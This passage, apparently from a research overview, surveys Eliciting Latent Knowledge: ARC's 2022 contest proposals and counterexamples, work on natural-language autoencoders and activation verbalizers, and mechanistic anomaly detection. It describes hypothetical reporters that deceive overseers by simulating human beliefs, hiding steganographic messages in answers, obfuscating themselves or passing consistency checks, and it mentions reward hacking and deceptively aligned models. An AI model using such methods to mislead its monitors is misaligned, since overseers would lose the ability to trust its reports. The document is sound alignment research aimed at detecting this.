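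In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small Qwen model learning to answer science questions got worse even as its reward rose sharply. Of the combinations of model and subject tested, the only stable one was a model specialized in mathematics and trained on mathematics with majority voting. Even that model collapsed after about 200 steps when it was rewarded for confidence in its own words. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also found that models collapsed earlier with 16 or more samples per question, under majority voting and several rewards for certainty. In its experiments, however, the same confidence reward was stable but produced little improvement.

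Some methods try to make agreement more informative. The survey describes one that checks how steadily each whole chain of reasoning supports its own answer and how long competing answers remain plausible. Another detects when the correct answer is disappearing from the votes and intervenes before the wrong majority becomes established. Both still rely on the model's own answers as evidence.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers an explanation for why majority voting often works about as well as checking answers against the truth. The effect of errors in the reward depends on whether they have a component in common across a whole batch of questions. Unrelated wrong votes push the model in different directions and can largely cancel out. The errors of a human simulator would be much less likely to cancel, because they all push the model towards what people believe.

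## Penalties proposed in the 2022 prize contest

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for training strategies that could handle every counterexample on its published list. To make such a strategy fail, the breaker would need to assume something new about the test case. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a qualifying entry would win at least $5,000 even if it didn't solve ELK, and the best could win $50,000.

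ARC listed the features that had made its own penalties fail, such as an enormous predictor with a short description. It advised anyone proposing a penalty to find at least one concrete case with all these features in which the penalty favours the direct translator.

Entrants also had to allow for tampering that no later experiment would expose. One earlier idea called a scene suspicious if a few actions could make it look wrong, on the assumption that exposing real tampering takes fewer steps than tampering from scratch. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes a hypothetical AI whose tampering takes 10N + 100 steps to carry out and N steps to undo. After 2,100 steps of tampering, exposing it takes 200 steps, but tampering from scratch can take as few as 110. The tampered scene would therefore seem less suspicious than an untouched one.

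The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and awarded $70,000, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Sam Marks won the largest prize, $20,000. Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000 but couldn't accept it because he was on ARC's board. Over the whole contest, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 through 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each.

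An honourable mention usually meant that the idea was interesting but failed without any substantial new assumption. The awards are only a rough guide to this, because the Alignment Research Center says it made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It also found that most entries explored approaches it had already considered.

### Rewarding answers that vary

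Because a human simulator gives the same answers whenever the predicted video is the same, several entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. Trainers could measure how hard the answers are to predict, or how much they change when the predictor's state changes.

A bad reporter can earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed, the arbitrary number a computer starts from when it generates random-looking choices. The reporter computes which worlds a person would consider possible after seeing the video, then uses the digits of the predictor's state to select one of them.

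Suppose the vault contains a closed box, and a person thinks it equally likely to hold tools, papers, cash or nothing. A reporter that picks among these at random produces 2 bits of variation per answer. If the box really holds tools nine times in ten and papers otherwise, the direct translator produces only 0.47 bits, so the reward favours the invented answers.

The random-seed reporter is barely more complex than the human simulator. ARC's list already included cases where simulation is far simpler and faster than translation, so the best proposals of this kind received honourable mentions.

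### Detecting a human simulator by its other uses

A human simulator contains a description of how people think, which ought to make it useful for predicting other things about them. Some entrants proposed training another model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations and penalizing the reporter if the predictions were good. Others proposed measuring how much the reporter must change before it predicts people well, or looking for structural similarities between the reporter and a known model of people.

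The direct translator also predicts people's answers when people are right, so these tests need an aspect of human behaviour that differs from good reporting. One option is to predict how people would answer questions they are unsure about, since those questions are missing from the training data. Another is to predict how uncertain people say they are.

ARC's counterexample is an obfuscated human simulator, one rewritten so that it behaves as before but is hard to understand or reuse in parts. Such a simulator could answer the reporter's questions while being useless for any other prediction about people. Recovering the description of people from it might be harder than learning one from scratch. ARC's extreme example is indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method that many researchers think is possible, but ARC notes that simpler obfuscation would defeat every concrete proposal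 in this family.

Obfuscation adds length and computation, so this counterexample works only if the gap between simulation and translation is large. The contest allowed this gap to be arbitrarily large. The penalty itself pushes training toward a scrambled simulator, which weakens the objection that gradient descent might not find one.

The same trick defeats a stronger version of the specificity penalty. ARC's spot-checking simulator works with only one predictor, but removing the check would make it work with many. Two entrants therefore proposed penalizing reporters that a small change would make compatible with other predictors. Scrambling the simulator and its check together prevents any small change from removing the check.

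### Rewarding answers that help a second AI

The largest group of winners, eighteen people including Carl Shulman, Mary Phuong and Victoria Krakovna, proposed variations on rewarding information that is useful instead of merely variable. They would give the reporter's answers to a second AI and reward the reporter according to how well that AI then did a task. The most common task was to guess the predictor's activations, and others were to predict future observations or to attack or defend sensors.

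This deals with the simplest random-seed reporter if the second AI has limited computing power. That reporter's random choices depend on the predictor's state, but working out the state from them may be very hard. True answers describe the state in a much more usable form.

However, the reporter and the second AI can agree on a code that hides messages in ordinary text, which is called steganography. If each of 100 answers has two equally natural wordings, the choice of wording can carry 100 bits without changing what any answer means. The reporter can also send messages through its answers to questions that people can't check. If the true answer to such a question is "yes" 99 times in 100, an honest answer carries only about 0.08 bits, while an answer used as a code can carry a full bit. ARC thought that such channels almost always exist, so it gave honourable mentions to proposals that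 fail because of them.

Better entries tried to close these channels by removing variation in wording or allowing only a few possible answers, and by requiring answers to different questions to be consistent. A false statement about the box then has to agree with all of the reporter's other answers.

ARC replied that the reporter could encode its message in its choice of a whole possible world. Some facts, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, have almost no connection to the others, so a reporter can make them up without contradicting itself. Trainers can avoid plainly irrelevant questions, but tampering always leaves many facts that the video doesn't settle. One of these is whether anyone tampered at all, and a reporter might encode part of its message in that answer.

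The reporter has to find a consistent world that also encodes the right message, which may not be computationally feasible. ARC could imagine cases where it is, but called assuming feasibility a substantive additional pessimistic assumption and awarded prizes to the proposals whose counterexamples required it.

A related strategy makes the predictor depend on honest reports. The reporter translates the predictor's unfinished work into human concepts, another AI reasons about it as a person would, and the predictor uses the result. A human simulator would save no work, because it has to do the human reasoning before it can report anything. But the predictor could describe an imaginary world in which a computer in the corner is running a calculation the predictor needs, and everything depends on the output. The other AI would then do the calculation, even though the description would have almost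 nothing to do with the real vault.

Making the answers useful to a person doesn't help either. The human simulator already has access to the predicted video and outputs the story that best explains it in human terms, so a person who wants to forecast the video may find that story more useful than the truth.

### Requiring small changes to have small effects

Sam Marks proposed penalizing reporters whose answers change sharply when the world barely changes. In ARC's example, a robber blocks the camera with a screen that shows a film of the diamond. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and the time halves with each later attempt. On the tenth, it takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers for the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator switches on the tenth to reporting that the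 diamond is safe.

Christiano had earlier looked for this kind of continuity using changes that people can describe. The contest version would instead find pairs of inputs that produce similar activations in the predictor, and penalize the reporter for giving very different answers about them. It might use questions whose answers should change smoothly, such as where an object is.

Similar activations need not represent similar worlds. A predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, so that inserting the word "not" barely changes its activations but reverses their meaning. The direct translator's answers then have to change abruptly, and the human simulator's could easily be smoother. Training the predictor to use a more continuous representation may not help, because a slight change in a ball's momentum can decide which side of a ridge it rolls down, and so where it is a few seconds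 later. ARC knew of no definition of continuity that made the direct translator smoother than the human simulator in such cases.

### Compressing the predictor's state

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and an entrant known only as P, proposed compressing the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. The compressed version should contain enough information to answer a large set of questions, but not enough to reconstruct the video. Without the video, a reporter could less easily predict what people will believe.

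The compressor might simulate the human itself. It could work out how likely a person would consider each possible set of answers, then give the most likely sets the shortest codes. If a person is 99.9 per cent sure that the diamond is safe, an ideal code needs about 0.001 bits for "safe" and 10 bits for "gone". Such a code leaves out everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people, so it is shorter than any compressed state that would help a reporter translate. It also repeats the human simulator's mistakes.

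The obvious way to build such a code is to list every possible combination of answers, but 50 yes-or-no questions have about 10¹⁵ combinations. ARC says shortcuts exist in some settings, but that assuming one is available is a further pessimistic assumption. In practice, ARC expected the best compressor to translate in some places and imitate people in others. I think compression is one of the proposals with a weaker case against it, since it does make it harder for a bad reporter to succeed.

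### Changing the predictor through the reporter

Abram Demski's prize-winning proposal tests whether the reporter's answers correspond to causes inside the predictor. It works like this:

1. Ask the reporter a question Q, then choose a different answer A, such as "the diamond is gone" instead of "the diamond is there".
2. Find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter answer A.
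3. Recompute everything in the predictor that depends on the changed parts.
4. Ask the reporter further questions and have a person judge whether the new answers make sense together.

If the reporter translates, removing the diamond in step 2 should have sensible consequences in step 4. A human simulator depends only on the predicted observations, so the smallest change that produces a different answer might alter just the picture at the end of the calculation.

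The test is easiest to define when each answer depends on a few fixed parts of the predictor. The predictor may lack this structure, which is also the problem with limiting a reporter to fixed activations. A bad reporter can then pass the test by using one small part of the predictor as a signal. When the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person watching the video. When something has altered the signal, it treats the change as a coded instruction, such as "suppose the diamond were gone", and simulates a person reasoning from that assumption.

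In an invented example, removing the diamond properly might require changing 5,000 activations, while writing the instruction into the signal requires changing 20. Step 2 selects the smallest change, so it changes the signal. The person then sees answers that all make sense, although the diamond is still there in the predictor's model of the world.

### Describing activations in words

Researchers have since trained language models on something close to the most common second-AI proposal. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two models. The verbalizer receives an activation *h* from a target model and writes a description *z*. The reconstructor receives only *z* and tries to rebuild *h*. Training minimizes the average of

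loss = ‖*h* − reconstruction(*z*)‖².

Unlike the contest entries, this objective includes no questions with correct answers. It doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. Both models start as copies of the target model and are first trained on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote after reading the input text. The verbalizer therefore starts by imitating another model's guesses about the target's internal processing. Without this initial training, some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Training also penalizes the verbalizer for moving too far from its starting behaviour.

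The finished descriptions let the reconstructor recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations. To check for a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse. This rules out much of the simple steganography that ARC described, but it doesn't test ARC's harder case, in which the message is hidden in the description's claims and survives rewording.

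Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can exclude a code of this kind. Let σ be any rule that swaps texts one for one. If the verbalizer writes σ(*z*) instead of *z*, and the reconstructor reverses the swap before doing anything else, then

reconstruction(σ⁻¹(σ(*z*))) = reconstruction(*z*).

The score stays the same even if σ swaps "the diamond is safe" and "the diamond is gone". The proof shows that such a pair of models could exist, but it doesn't show that training would produce one.

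An experiment by Zhang and Turner suggests that the worry applies in practice. They prepared one verbalizer to make plausible claims and another to make implausible ones. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of an implausible claim that a baking recipe is about dogs. After training, reconstruction recovered 70 per cent of the variance with the first verbalizer and 68 per cent with the second. Yet judges then rated only 7.6 per cent of the first verbalizer's claims plausible, down from 21 per cent before training, and 0.7 per cent of the second's.

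Denamganaï also tested whether descriptions help a reader tell true accounts from false ones. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote a short true account and up to eight false versions that changed one or two claims. Another model then had to pick the true account, using a description of a single activation. The score was

gain = (accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor),

where accuracy is the share of false versions that the true account beats, and the floor is the accuracy with a description from a different conversation. The gain was 12 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25 per cent for Gemma-3-12B. With the transcript instead, it was 92 to 100 per cent. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an account came from, which is closer to what reconstruction rewards.

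### Reading the model's state or guessing from its input

A description can be accurate without revealing anything the target model inferred. The verbalizer might recover the input text from the activations and then reason about that text using its own knowledge. The verbalizer would then closely resemble a human simulator.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that some common tests can't detect this. The tests ask for facts such as a country's currency. On Llama 3.1 8B, a verbalizer trained to answer questions about activations averaged 64 per cent accuracy, the same as the ordinary model given only the text. On Ministral 8B, the text-only model scored 68 per cent and the verbalizer 61 per cent.

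They then taught the target model facts about imaginary people that the verbalizer had never seen. The results for questions about each person's country were:

| What the target model learned | Verbalizer reading activations | Text-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that fit the people's names | 72% | 36% |
| Countries shuffled among the people | 3% | 2% |
| Invented names and countries | 0% | 0% |

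The verbalizer did well only when the country could be guessed from the name. In a further test, Li and colleagues taught facts about invented people to the verbalizer but not to the target, so the target's activations couldn't have contained them. The verbalizer still gave those facts as answers to 12 to 45 per cent of the questions, depending on the topic.

More varied training can produce verbalizers that do read the target's state. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on about a million examples, including questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classifications and predictions of nearby text. They tested these oracles on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Although the oracle had seen only activations from the original model and the prompts didn't contain the word, it named the word 21 per cent of the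 time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. Using a copy of the target as the verbalizer may also help. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Qwen3-8B was the best of the models tested at predicting how changes to its own activations would affect its output.

But a verbalizer that starts as a copy of the model it describes also has knowledge of its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed errors in the model that scored its answers. Auditing agents that could read a verbalizer's descriptions of its activations found the cause of its behaviour without seeing any of its training data. The verbalizer had started as a copy of the audited model, so its own weights also contained that information. This hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know whether a model has learned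 something, but it matters for ELK because people need to know what the predictor concluded about one particular scene.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, came closer to testing this. They asked Qwen3-8B for a blog author's age group, a book's historical period and an essay writer's native language. With almost all of 32 wordings of the question, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. The text did contain the information, since Claude Opus 4.8 could infer much more of it by reading. But ELK only requires the reporter to pass on conclusions that the predictor has drawn and its questioners have not, and those conclusions can all follow from the predictor's input.

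Better reconstruction didn't always bring out more of this knowledge. Accuracy on the books' historical period rose early in training, then fell while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful for rebuilding the activation may displace details useful to an auditor, and note that repeating the input word for word would also satisfy the objective. Near the end of training, they added a judge that rewarded true statements and penalized false ones, which reduced false claims. The judge could check only claims about the text, so it would not penalize a false claim about what the model believes.

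It is also hard to check whether a description of a model's internal state reflects what the model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's states mentioned being under evaluation more often in test scenarios, and less often when the scenarios were made more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a state representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format would change in the same way, whether or not the model believed it was being tested.

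Descriptions also reveal little about why a model gave an answer. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents that could also use activation oracles or natural language autoencoders did no better than agents that saw only the transcript. When an edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

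The missing information may still be in the activations. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then removed the hint to see whether it had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence from the activation, but the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint.

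## Combining the penalties

The penalties fail in different cases. A complexity penalty fails when translation needs a long dictionary, a time penalty fails when the training questions are easy, and a specificity penalty fails when the predictor is short to describe. A combination might work where each penalty fails alone, but adding them together doesn't guarantee this. If the direct translator is worse by a million units on one term and better by a thousand on each of the others, it still has the higher total penalty.

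### Counting gates

In 2022, Evan Hubinger and Kate Woolverton worked out a combination that starts from circuit size. They treat the reporter *f* as a circuit of logic gates, write *c*(*f*) for its number of gates, and give it the prior probability

*p*(*f*) = 2^−*c*(*f*).

The "circuit prior" halves a circuit's probability for each extra gate, which penalizes both description and computation. A circuit has no loops, so a rule that a program could store once and run a million times has to appear in the circuit a million times. The gate count therefore rises with both the number of different rules and how often the circuit uses them.

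This removes the need to weigh length against time by hand. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* warns that such a weighting could favour the human simulator unless it is adjusted very carefully.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues that penalizing length and time together disfavours the deceptively aligned models discussed earlier. The honest model is the longer one in that setting too, because it stores the trainers' goal. The argument is weaker for ELK, because the translator may need a dictionary bigger than the predictor, whereas the honest model has only one goal to store.

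Hubinger and Woolverton agreed with ARC that penalizing computation was the most promising approach on offer, and found none of the contest entries much more compelling than the circuit prior. They were less hopeful about consistency checks. A bad reporter could imitate people on the questions people can answer, and take its other answers from whichever consistent world needs the fewest gates. Still, the made-up world costs the simulator extra gates, while the translator already has the predictor's world to draw on. The checks can therefore only help, provided that the translator passes them. (As ARC's own example showed, mistaken human expectations can make an honest reporter look inconsistent.)

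### Describing the predictor too

Hubinger and Woolverton's main addition was a repaired specificity penalty. They had noticed a cheat simpler than ARC's spot-checking simulator, and the repair deals with it. In this cheat, a bad reporter only needs to memorize the predictor's size, or the norm of its parameters, and output nonsense for anything smaller.

In the earlier example, ARC's pseudocode gave the human simulator a penalty of 911 and the translator a penalty of 300, because the simulator also worked with a much simpler predictor. A simulator that checks the norm does not work with any simpler predictor, so its penalty falls to little more than its own norm of 11. Requiring the alternative predictor to predict well too does not help if the real predictor is already the simplest one that does, because the search will then return the real predictor for every reporter and the penalty will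 no longer distinguish between them.

The repaired version goes back to the idea behind the penalty and counts

total = *c*(*f*) + bits needed to pick out the real predictor from all those that work with *f*.

Knowing a predictor's size hardly helps to identify it, because there are about 2ⁿ predictors of *n* gates and specifying the real one still takes about *n* bits. The cheat therefore no longer gives any advantage. Hubinger and Woolverton attribute ARC's problem to starting from an approximation that replaces this whole term with the size of the smallest compatible predictor.

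To see how the reporters compare, take a predictor of 1,000 gates, 200 of which model people. The human simulator reads its model of people from those 200 and adds 300 gates of its own. The translator has 1,050 gates, and each checking routine below adds 20 unless stated otherwise. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Reporter | Its own gates | Predictor left to describe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
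| Direct translator | 1,050 | 0 | 1,050 |
| Human simulator | 300 | 800 | 1,100 |
| Simulator that checks the predictor's size | 320 | 800 | 1,120 |
| Simulator that checks 800 gates one by one | 1,120 | 0 | 1,120 |
| Simulator with a clever 100-gate check | 400 | 0 | 400 |

On gates alone the translator would lose by 1,050 to 300. The extra term reverses this because the translator does almost none of the work of answering, so it needs nearly the whole predictor to be in place. The simulator works with any predictor that contains the same model of people. In general, the translator beats the plain simulator when

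translator's gates < simulator's gates + gates in the part of the predictor that doesn't model people.

One way for a smaller predictor to satisfy the translator is to simulate people, then convert their answers back into the concepts that the translator takes as input. This conversion should take about as many gates as the translator itself, so it saves gates only when the translator is smaller than the real predictor. In that case, the translator still has a lower total than the simulator. With a translator of 400 gates, the fake predictor takes 400 + 300 + 200 = 900 gates. That leaves 100 gates to describe, for a total of 500, compared with 1,100 for the simulator.

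### Where the combination still fails

The last row of the table is the dangerous one. Checking gates one by one never gives a net reduction, since each gate checked adds a gate to the reporter and removes only one from what is left to describe. Checking a hash of the predictor, a short summary computed from all of it, also adds gates to the reporter and reduces what is left to describe. ARC's random spot checks added little running time, but they need a large circuit here, because a circuit that can inspect any one of 800 gates must have connections to all 800.

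A clever check would have to look at a few results inside the predictor that together determine the values of the gates it doesn't look at. Hubinger and Woolverton argue that this is hard, assuming the predictor was trained with a simplicity prior. If the check had a shorter description than the predictor, then "the smallest model that passes this check" would be a shorter way to specify the predictor, and training would have produced that instead. The check must therefore use fewer gates than the predictor but have a longer description. They couldn't rule out such a check. Even if one exists, it adds to the simulator's penalty, so the translator compares slightly better than it would without the extra term.

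The combination also fails when the translator is much larger than the predictor. A 5,000-gate translator loses to the plain simulator by 5,000 to 1,100. This is ARC's old counterexample, a predictor with short physical laws and a long dictionary. Hubinger and Woolverton thought it much less likely under a circuit prior but gave no argument. One reason to agree is that applying a short law to a trillion atoms takes at least a trillion gates, so the predictor no longer counts as small. But the translator may also need many gates to examine those atoms, and nobody has shown which gate count grows faster. If Christiano was right that a reporter needs little more than the relevant part of the predictor, the translator should usually fall within the margin.

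The extra term also penalizes lookup tables. A reporter that stores answers it could have read from the predictor depends less on the predictor, which leaves more of the predictor to describe. Hubinger and Woolverton expected this to make reporters generalize better than under the circuit prior alone. They left the implementation for later, suggesting only that it start from distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another.

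Real training may not follow a circuit prior. The commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* who stressed random initialization points out that extremely wide networks learn almost no new features in training, so a circuit that is unlikely to be present at the start has almost no effect on the output, even if it needs few gates. The commenter suggests programming some circuits into the network by hand and seeing whether training learns to use them. Doing this for ELK would require people to already know part of the translation.

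The earlier problem of inner search also remains, since a small circuit may select whichever reporter is easiest to find. A project that Hubinger mentored looked for priors that such an inner search would preserve. One candidate lets each gate send its output to only one place. The circuit is then a tree, and the smallest tree for a set of tasks contains the smallest tree for each task, because the tasks can't share parts. But even a circuit that adds two binary digits normally reuses its results, so this rule would make most programs far larger. A commenter proposed letting the circuit share parts but penalizing it for the size it would have as a tree.

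### Forcing a bad reporter to translate

ARC's own combinations start from the penalties on computation time and late computations, and use consistency checks to support them. One combination aims for the weaker result described earlier, a reporter that may be dishonest but contains a translator people can extract.

Suppose that a shortcut answers 900 of 1,000 training questions at a cost of 10 units each. Take the other costs from the example of the fake screen, where translation cost 350 units and human simulation 1,050. The average costs are then:

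- translation for every question: 350
- the shortcut, with simulation for the rest: 114
- the shortcut, with translation for the rest: 44

The cheapest reporter is dishonest whenever the shortcut misfires, but it has had to learn to translate. To extract the translator without knowing the shortcuts in advance, Christiano and colleagues would use imitative generalization, roughly like this:

1. Ask people, with AI assistants, to play the reporter's training game, in which they try to answer the questions well at a low penalty.
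2. Search for the information that most improves their score. This should include both the translator and the shortcuts.
3. Give the same people the same information, but now ask them for the best answers they can give, whatever the penalty.

Step 3 is possible because people can tell the difference between scoring well and telling the truth. Someone who learns the rule "say yes if nobody will notice the theft" can recognize it as a trick and stop using it, but training a network only on the game gives it no incentive to do the same.

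This may be less efficient than ordinary training, but it could also be easier, because the people already know a great deal about the world, while the network would have to learn both how to play the game and how to translate. The search might also find only the clues that a bad reporter uses to work out how to translate, and the people and their assistants would then have to work out the translation from those clues themselves.

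None of this helps if shortcuts can answer every training question, because then nothing forces the reporter to translate. Christiano and colleagues nevertheless thought their techniques might be quite close to dealing with ontology mismatch. On that view, most of the remaining difficulty comes from learned optimization, where the trained model searches for ways to lower its loss.

### Describing a concept by a few facts

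The specificity penalty uses the reporter to shorten the predictor's description. ARC's other combination uses consistency to shorten the reporter's description as well. Training specifies only part of the reporter, and an inner search fills in the rest so that the answers are consistent. Training then scores the completed reporter's answers and adjusts the part it specifies.

For example, suppose the predictor represents the world as quarks. A full dictionary would have to define "diamond" as an enormous family of quark configurations. The specified part could instead record that a diamond is a kind of configuration that is rare, occurs in the earth's mantle, and is hard and sparkly. The inner search looks for a kind of configuration that fits this description. If it finds the right one, other things people know about diamonds should also be true of it without being specified, which is evidence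 that the search has succeeded. The human simulator, by contrast, has to contain all those other facts.

This could help most where the specificity penalty fails. In the earlier example, with a predictor of only 2,000 bits, the total was 2,900 bits for the human simulator and at least 25,000 for the translator, nearly all of it for the dictionary. If 700 bits of facts were enough to recover the dictionary, the translator and predictor together would take 2,700 bits, less than the human simulator's total. The inner search might take a very long time, but the reporter could run it once, before seeing any scene, and keep the result.

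The human simulator also fits the facts. Whether a person watching the video would believe there is a diamond is a function of the predictor's state, and under this function diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly because people believe they are. The specified part must therefore limit the search to a family of functions that contains the translator but not the simulator, and this limit must be short to describe. The counterexample to limiting a reporter to fixed activations would also apply to limiting the search to small, fixed groups of nodes.

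Researchers could use training to find the family of functions, or a penalty that favours some functions over others, instead of designing it themselves. Christiano and colleagues see this as the main advantage of the approach, since the rest of their work amounts to looking for such a penalty by hand. But they don't know whether a suitable family exists. They would try the method if nothing else worked, and say it gives little reassurance that ELK has a solution.

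### Training many reporters

ARC also said that if someone had handed it a powerful AI in 2021 with little time to prepare, it would have trained many reporters under different penalties and treated a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering.

The reasoning is that a reporter which does well in training and fails later has probably failed by giving the answer a person would believe. If reporters disagree about a plan, the alarming answer reflects something a person would have missed, so trainers should take it seriously even if all the other reporters disagree. They can also try a risky penalty or dataset without much worry, because if it favours the human simulator, the result is one more useless reporter among many.

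The argument requires that at least one reporter detect each real case of tampering, and that no reporter have an incentive to raise false alarms. Christiano and colleagues warn that it fails if training rewards any reporter for saying alarming things or merely for differing from the others. The contest proposals that rewarded varied answers would violate the second condition, since a reporter that picks random stories will sometimes pick one about a theft.

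How much it helps to use more reporters depends on how independent their failures are. If each of 20 reporters has a 10 per cent chance of being honest, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is honest is 88 per cent. If they all fail for the same reason, it stays at 10 per cent. Using more reporters can also block more safe plans. If each reporter wrongly reports tampering in 1 per cent of safe plans, 20 independent reporters would together block 18 per cent of them. And if every reporter simulates a human, the vault's search will still find plans that fool them all.

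ARC's list of things to vary aims at independence:

- **Penalties.** Some reporters would train under the noise version of the penalty on late computations, others under specificity, complexity and speed together. The weight on speed would vary from one reporter to the next, as would the definition of complexity. Imitative generalization would join this second mixture if anyone could get it to work.
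- **Questions.** Besides consistency checks, people would write questions that are easy for anyone who knows what happened but take a bad reporter a great deal of computation.
- **Labels.** Different people would supply them, since they make different mistakes. Some datasets would be small and extremely careful, and others would push for difficulty at the risk of more errors.
- **Secrecy.** The predictor would not see some of the reporters' training data, so that it couldn't be sure what the evaluators were able to detect.

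Christiano and colleagues thought that combining the penalties might work in practice for ontology mismatch, but would almost certainly fail for models large enough to do learned optimization. Without the ensemble, they would probably have recommended a much more conservative approach.

A reader of an early draft of ARC's report doubted that combining penalties would help. If the predictor's concepts are alien enough, "the person will say the diamond is there" may simply be easier to compute than the truth, and penalties on complexity, computation time and late computations would then all make things worse. One of the report's authors found this plausible for complexity, somewhat less so for time, and not very plausible for the best versions of the other penalties, such as those that reward a reporter for reusing the predictor's inference. He expected penalties to strengthen one another in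 only a few combinations. He thought more methods help mostly because each adds another reporter that might raise the alarm, and a reporter may take little compute to train compared with the predictor. He also said that ARC's worst-case reasoning was poorly suited to judging how likely each method was to help in practice.

Some entrants in the 2022 contest proposed using ensembles in the opposite way. They would train reporters on different data or from different random starting points, then keep those that agreed with the rest. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) objected that this can only help if some of the reporters are already direct translators, and that obtaining even one is most of the difficulty. If training favours human simulators, selecting for agreement will tend to favour them further, because they all predict the same people's answers. With 19 simulators and one translator,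 it would discard the translator, whereas ARC's earlier rule would stop the plan based on that translator's answer alone.

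## Asking why a reporter is consistent

A human simulator that corrects its correlations may look as consistent as a direct translator, but the two would be consistent for different reasons. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues thought this difference was probably their most exciting lead, although they admitted the idea was vague.

People expect a dropped object to fall. A predictor that forecasts videos well must contain some structure that makes objects fall, and the direct translator's answers match the expectation because they reveal that structure. The human simulator's answers match it because the simulator searches for a story that agrees with both the video and what people believe. If a bad reporter finds a cleverer way to pass the checks, how it works out what the trainers expect will often explain its consistency, with little reference to the predictor. ARC thought this would make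 the standard hard to cheat.

### The diamond from minute 10 to minute 11

Suppose people expect that a diamond in the room at minute 10 will probably still be there at minute 11. ARC uses "reason" to mean a way of verifying that a reporter's answers meet this expectation. One can always run the predictor and the reporter on many inputs and count how often the answers meet it, which ARC calls the reason "just because".

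The direct translator may have a much shorter reason. Suppose one neuron in the predictor represents whether the diamond is in the room at minute 10, another represents the same thing for minute 11, and a large weight connects them. With invented numbers, the second neuron might hold the probability

1 / (1 + e^−(8*x* − 4)),

where *x* is 1 if the diamond is there at minute 10 and 0 if it isn't. This gives 98.2 per cent in the first case and 1.8 per cent in the second, so two numbers are enough to show that the diamond tends to stay where it is. A complete reason might also have to include how active each neuron usually is, and someone might have to verify that too.

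No single weight accounts for the human simulator's consistency. The explanation has to cover why the predicted video shows a diamond in both minutes, and then why a person who watches such a video concludes that the diamond stayed put. The second part involves inference in the human network.

ARC wasn't sure this was the right definition. A reason might instead be a chain of small relationships that together explain a larger one, or a set of facts about which variables are independent of each other. Reasons might also be limited to relationships that hold for every input, though few useful ones do.

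### What trainers could do with a reason

Training would look for both a reporter and a reason why it is consistent, and the penalty would depend on the reason. The simplest version favours short reasons, in the hope of improving on the penalties for computation time and late computations.

Another version favours reasons located in the predictor over those in the reporter. This is closest to the original intuition, but ARC didn't know how to define where a reason is located.

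The most philosophical version treats the reason as evidence. Let H be the hypothesis that the predictor and the human are describing the same reality and that the reporter matches up the right parts of their models. Trainers would accept H if

P(reason given H) / P(reason given a random reporter) > 1 / P(H).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that H starts with a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If a correct reporter always satisfies some expectation and a random one satisfies it once in 1,024 tries, then satisfying it supplies 10 bits of evidence, and just over a hundred independent expectations would make H believable. The human simulator satisfies just as many, but it does so by searching until it finds a story that fits them, so anyone who knows about the search learns almost nothing from its success.

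### From reporters to explanations

By the end of 2022 ARC was working almost entirely on this approach, and had changed it. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published that November, asks for the reason behind the predictions themselves:

1. Collect situations in which the diamond appears safe and really is safe.
2. Explain, from the predictor's weights and the inputs, why it so often predicts a safe-looking diamond.
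3. When a new plan also leads to a safe-looking diamond, check whether the same explanation applies.

ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. The normal explanation might be that cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same, but only because the thief chose a fake that looks right. The normal explanation no longer applies, even if the fake matches the diamond atom for atom.

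This is an attractive answer to ontology mismatch because nobody has to define "diamond" in the predictor's terms. People only supply examples of sensor readings, and the explanation can use whatever concepts the predictor has. The test might also catch a deceptively aligned model, which would give good answers in training for one reason and bad ones in deployment for another.

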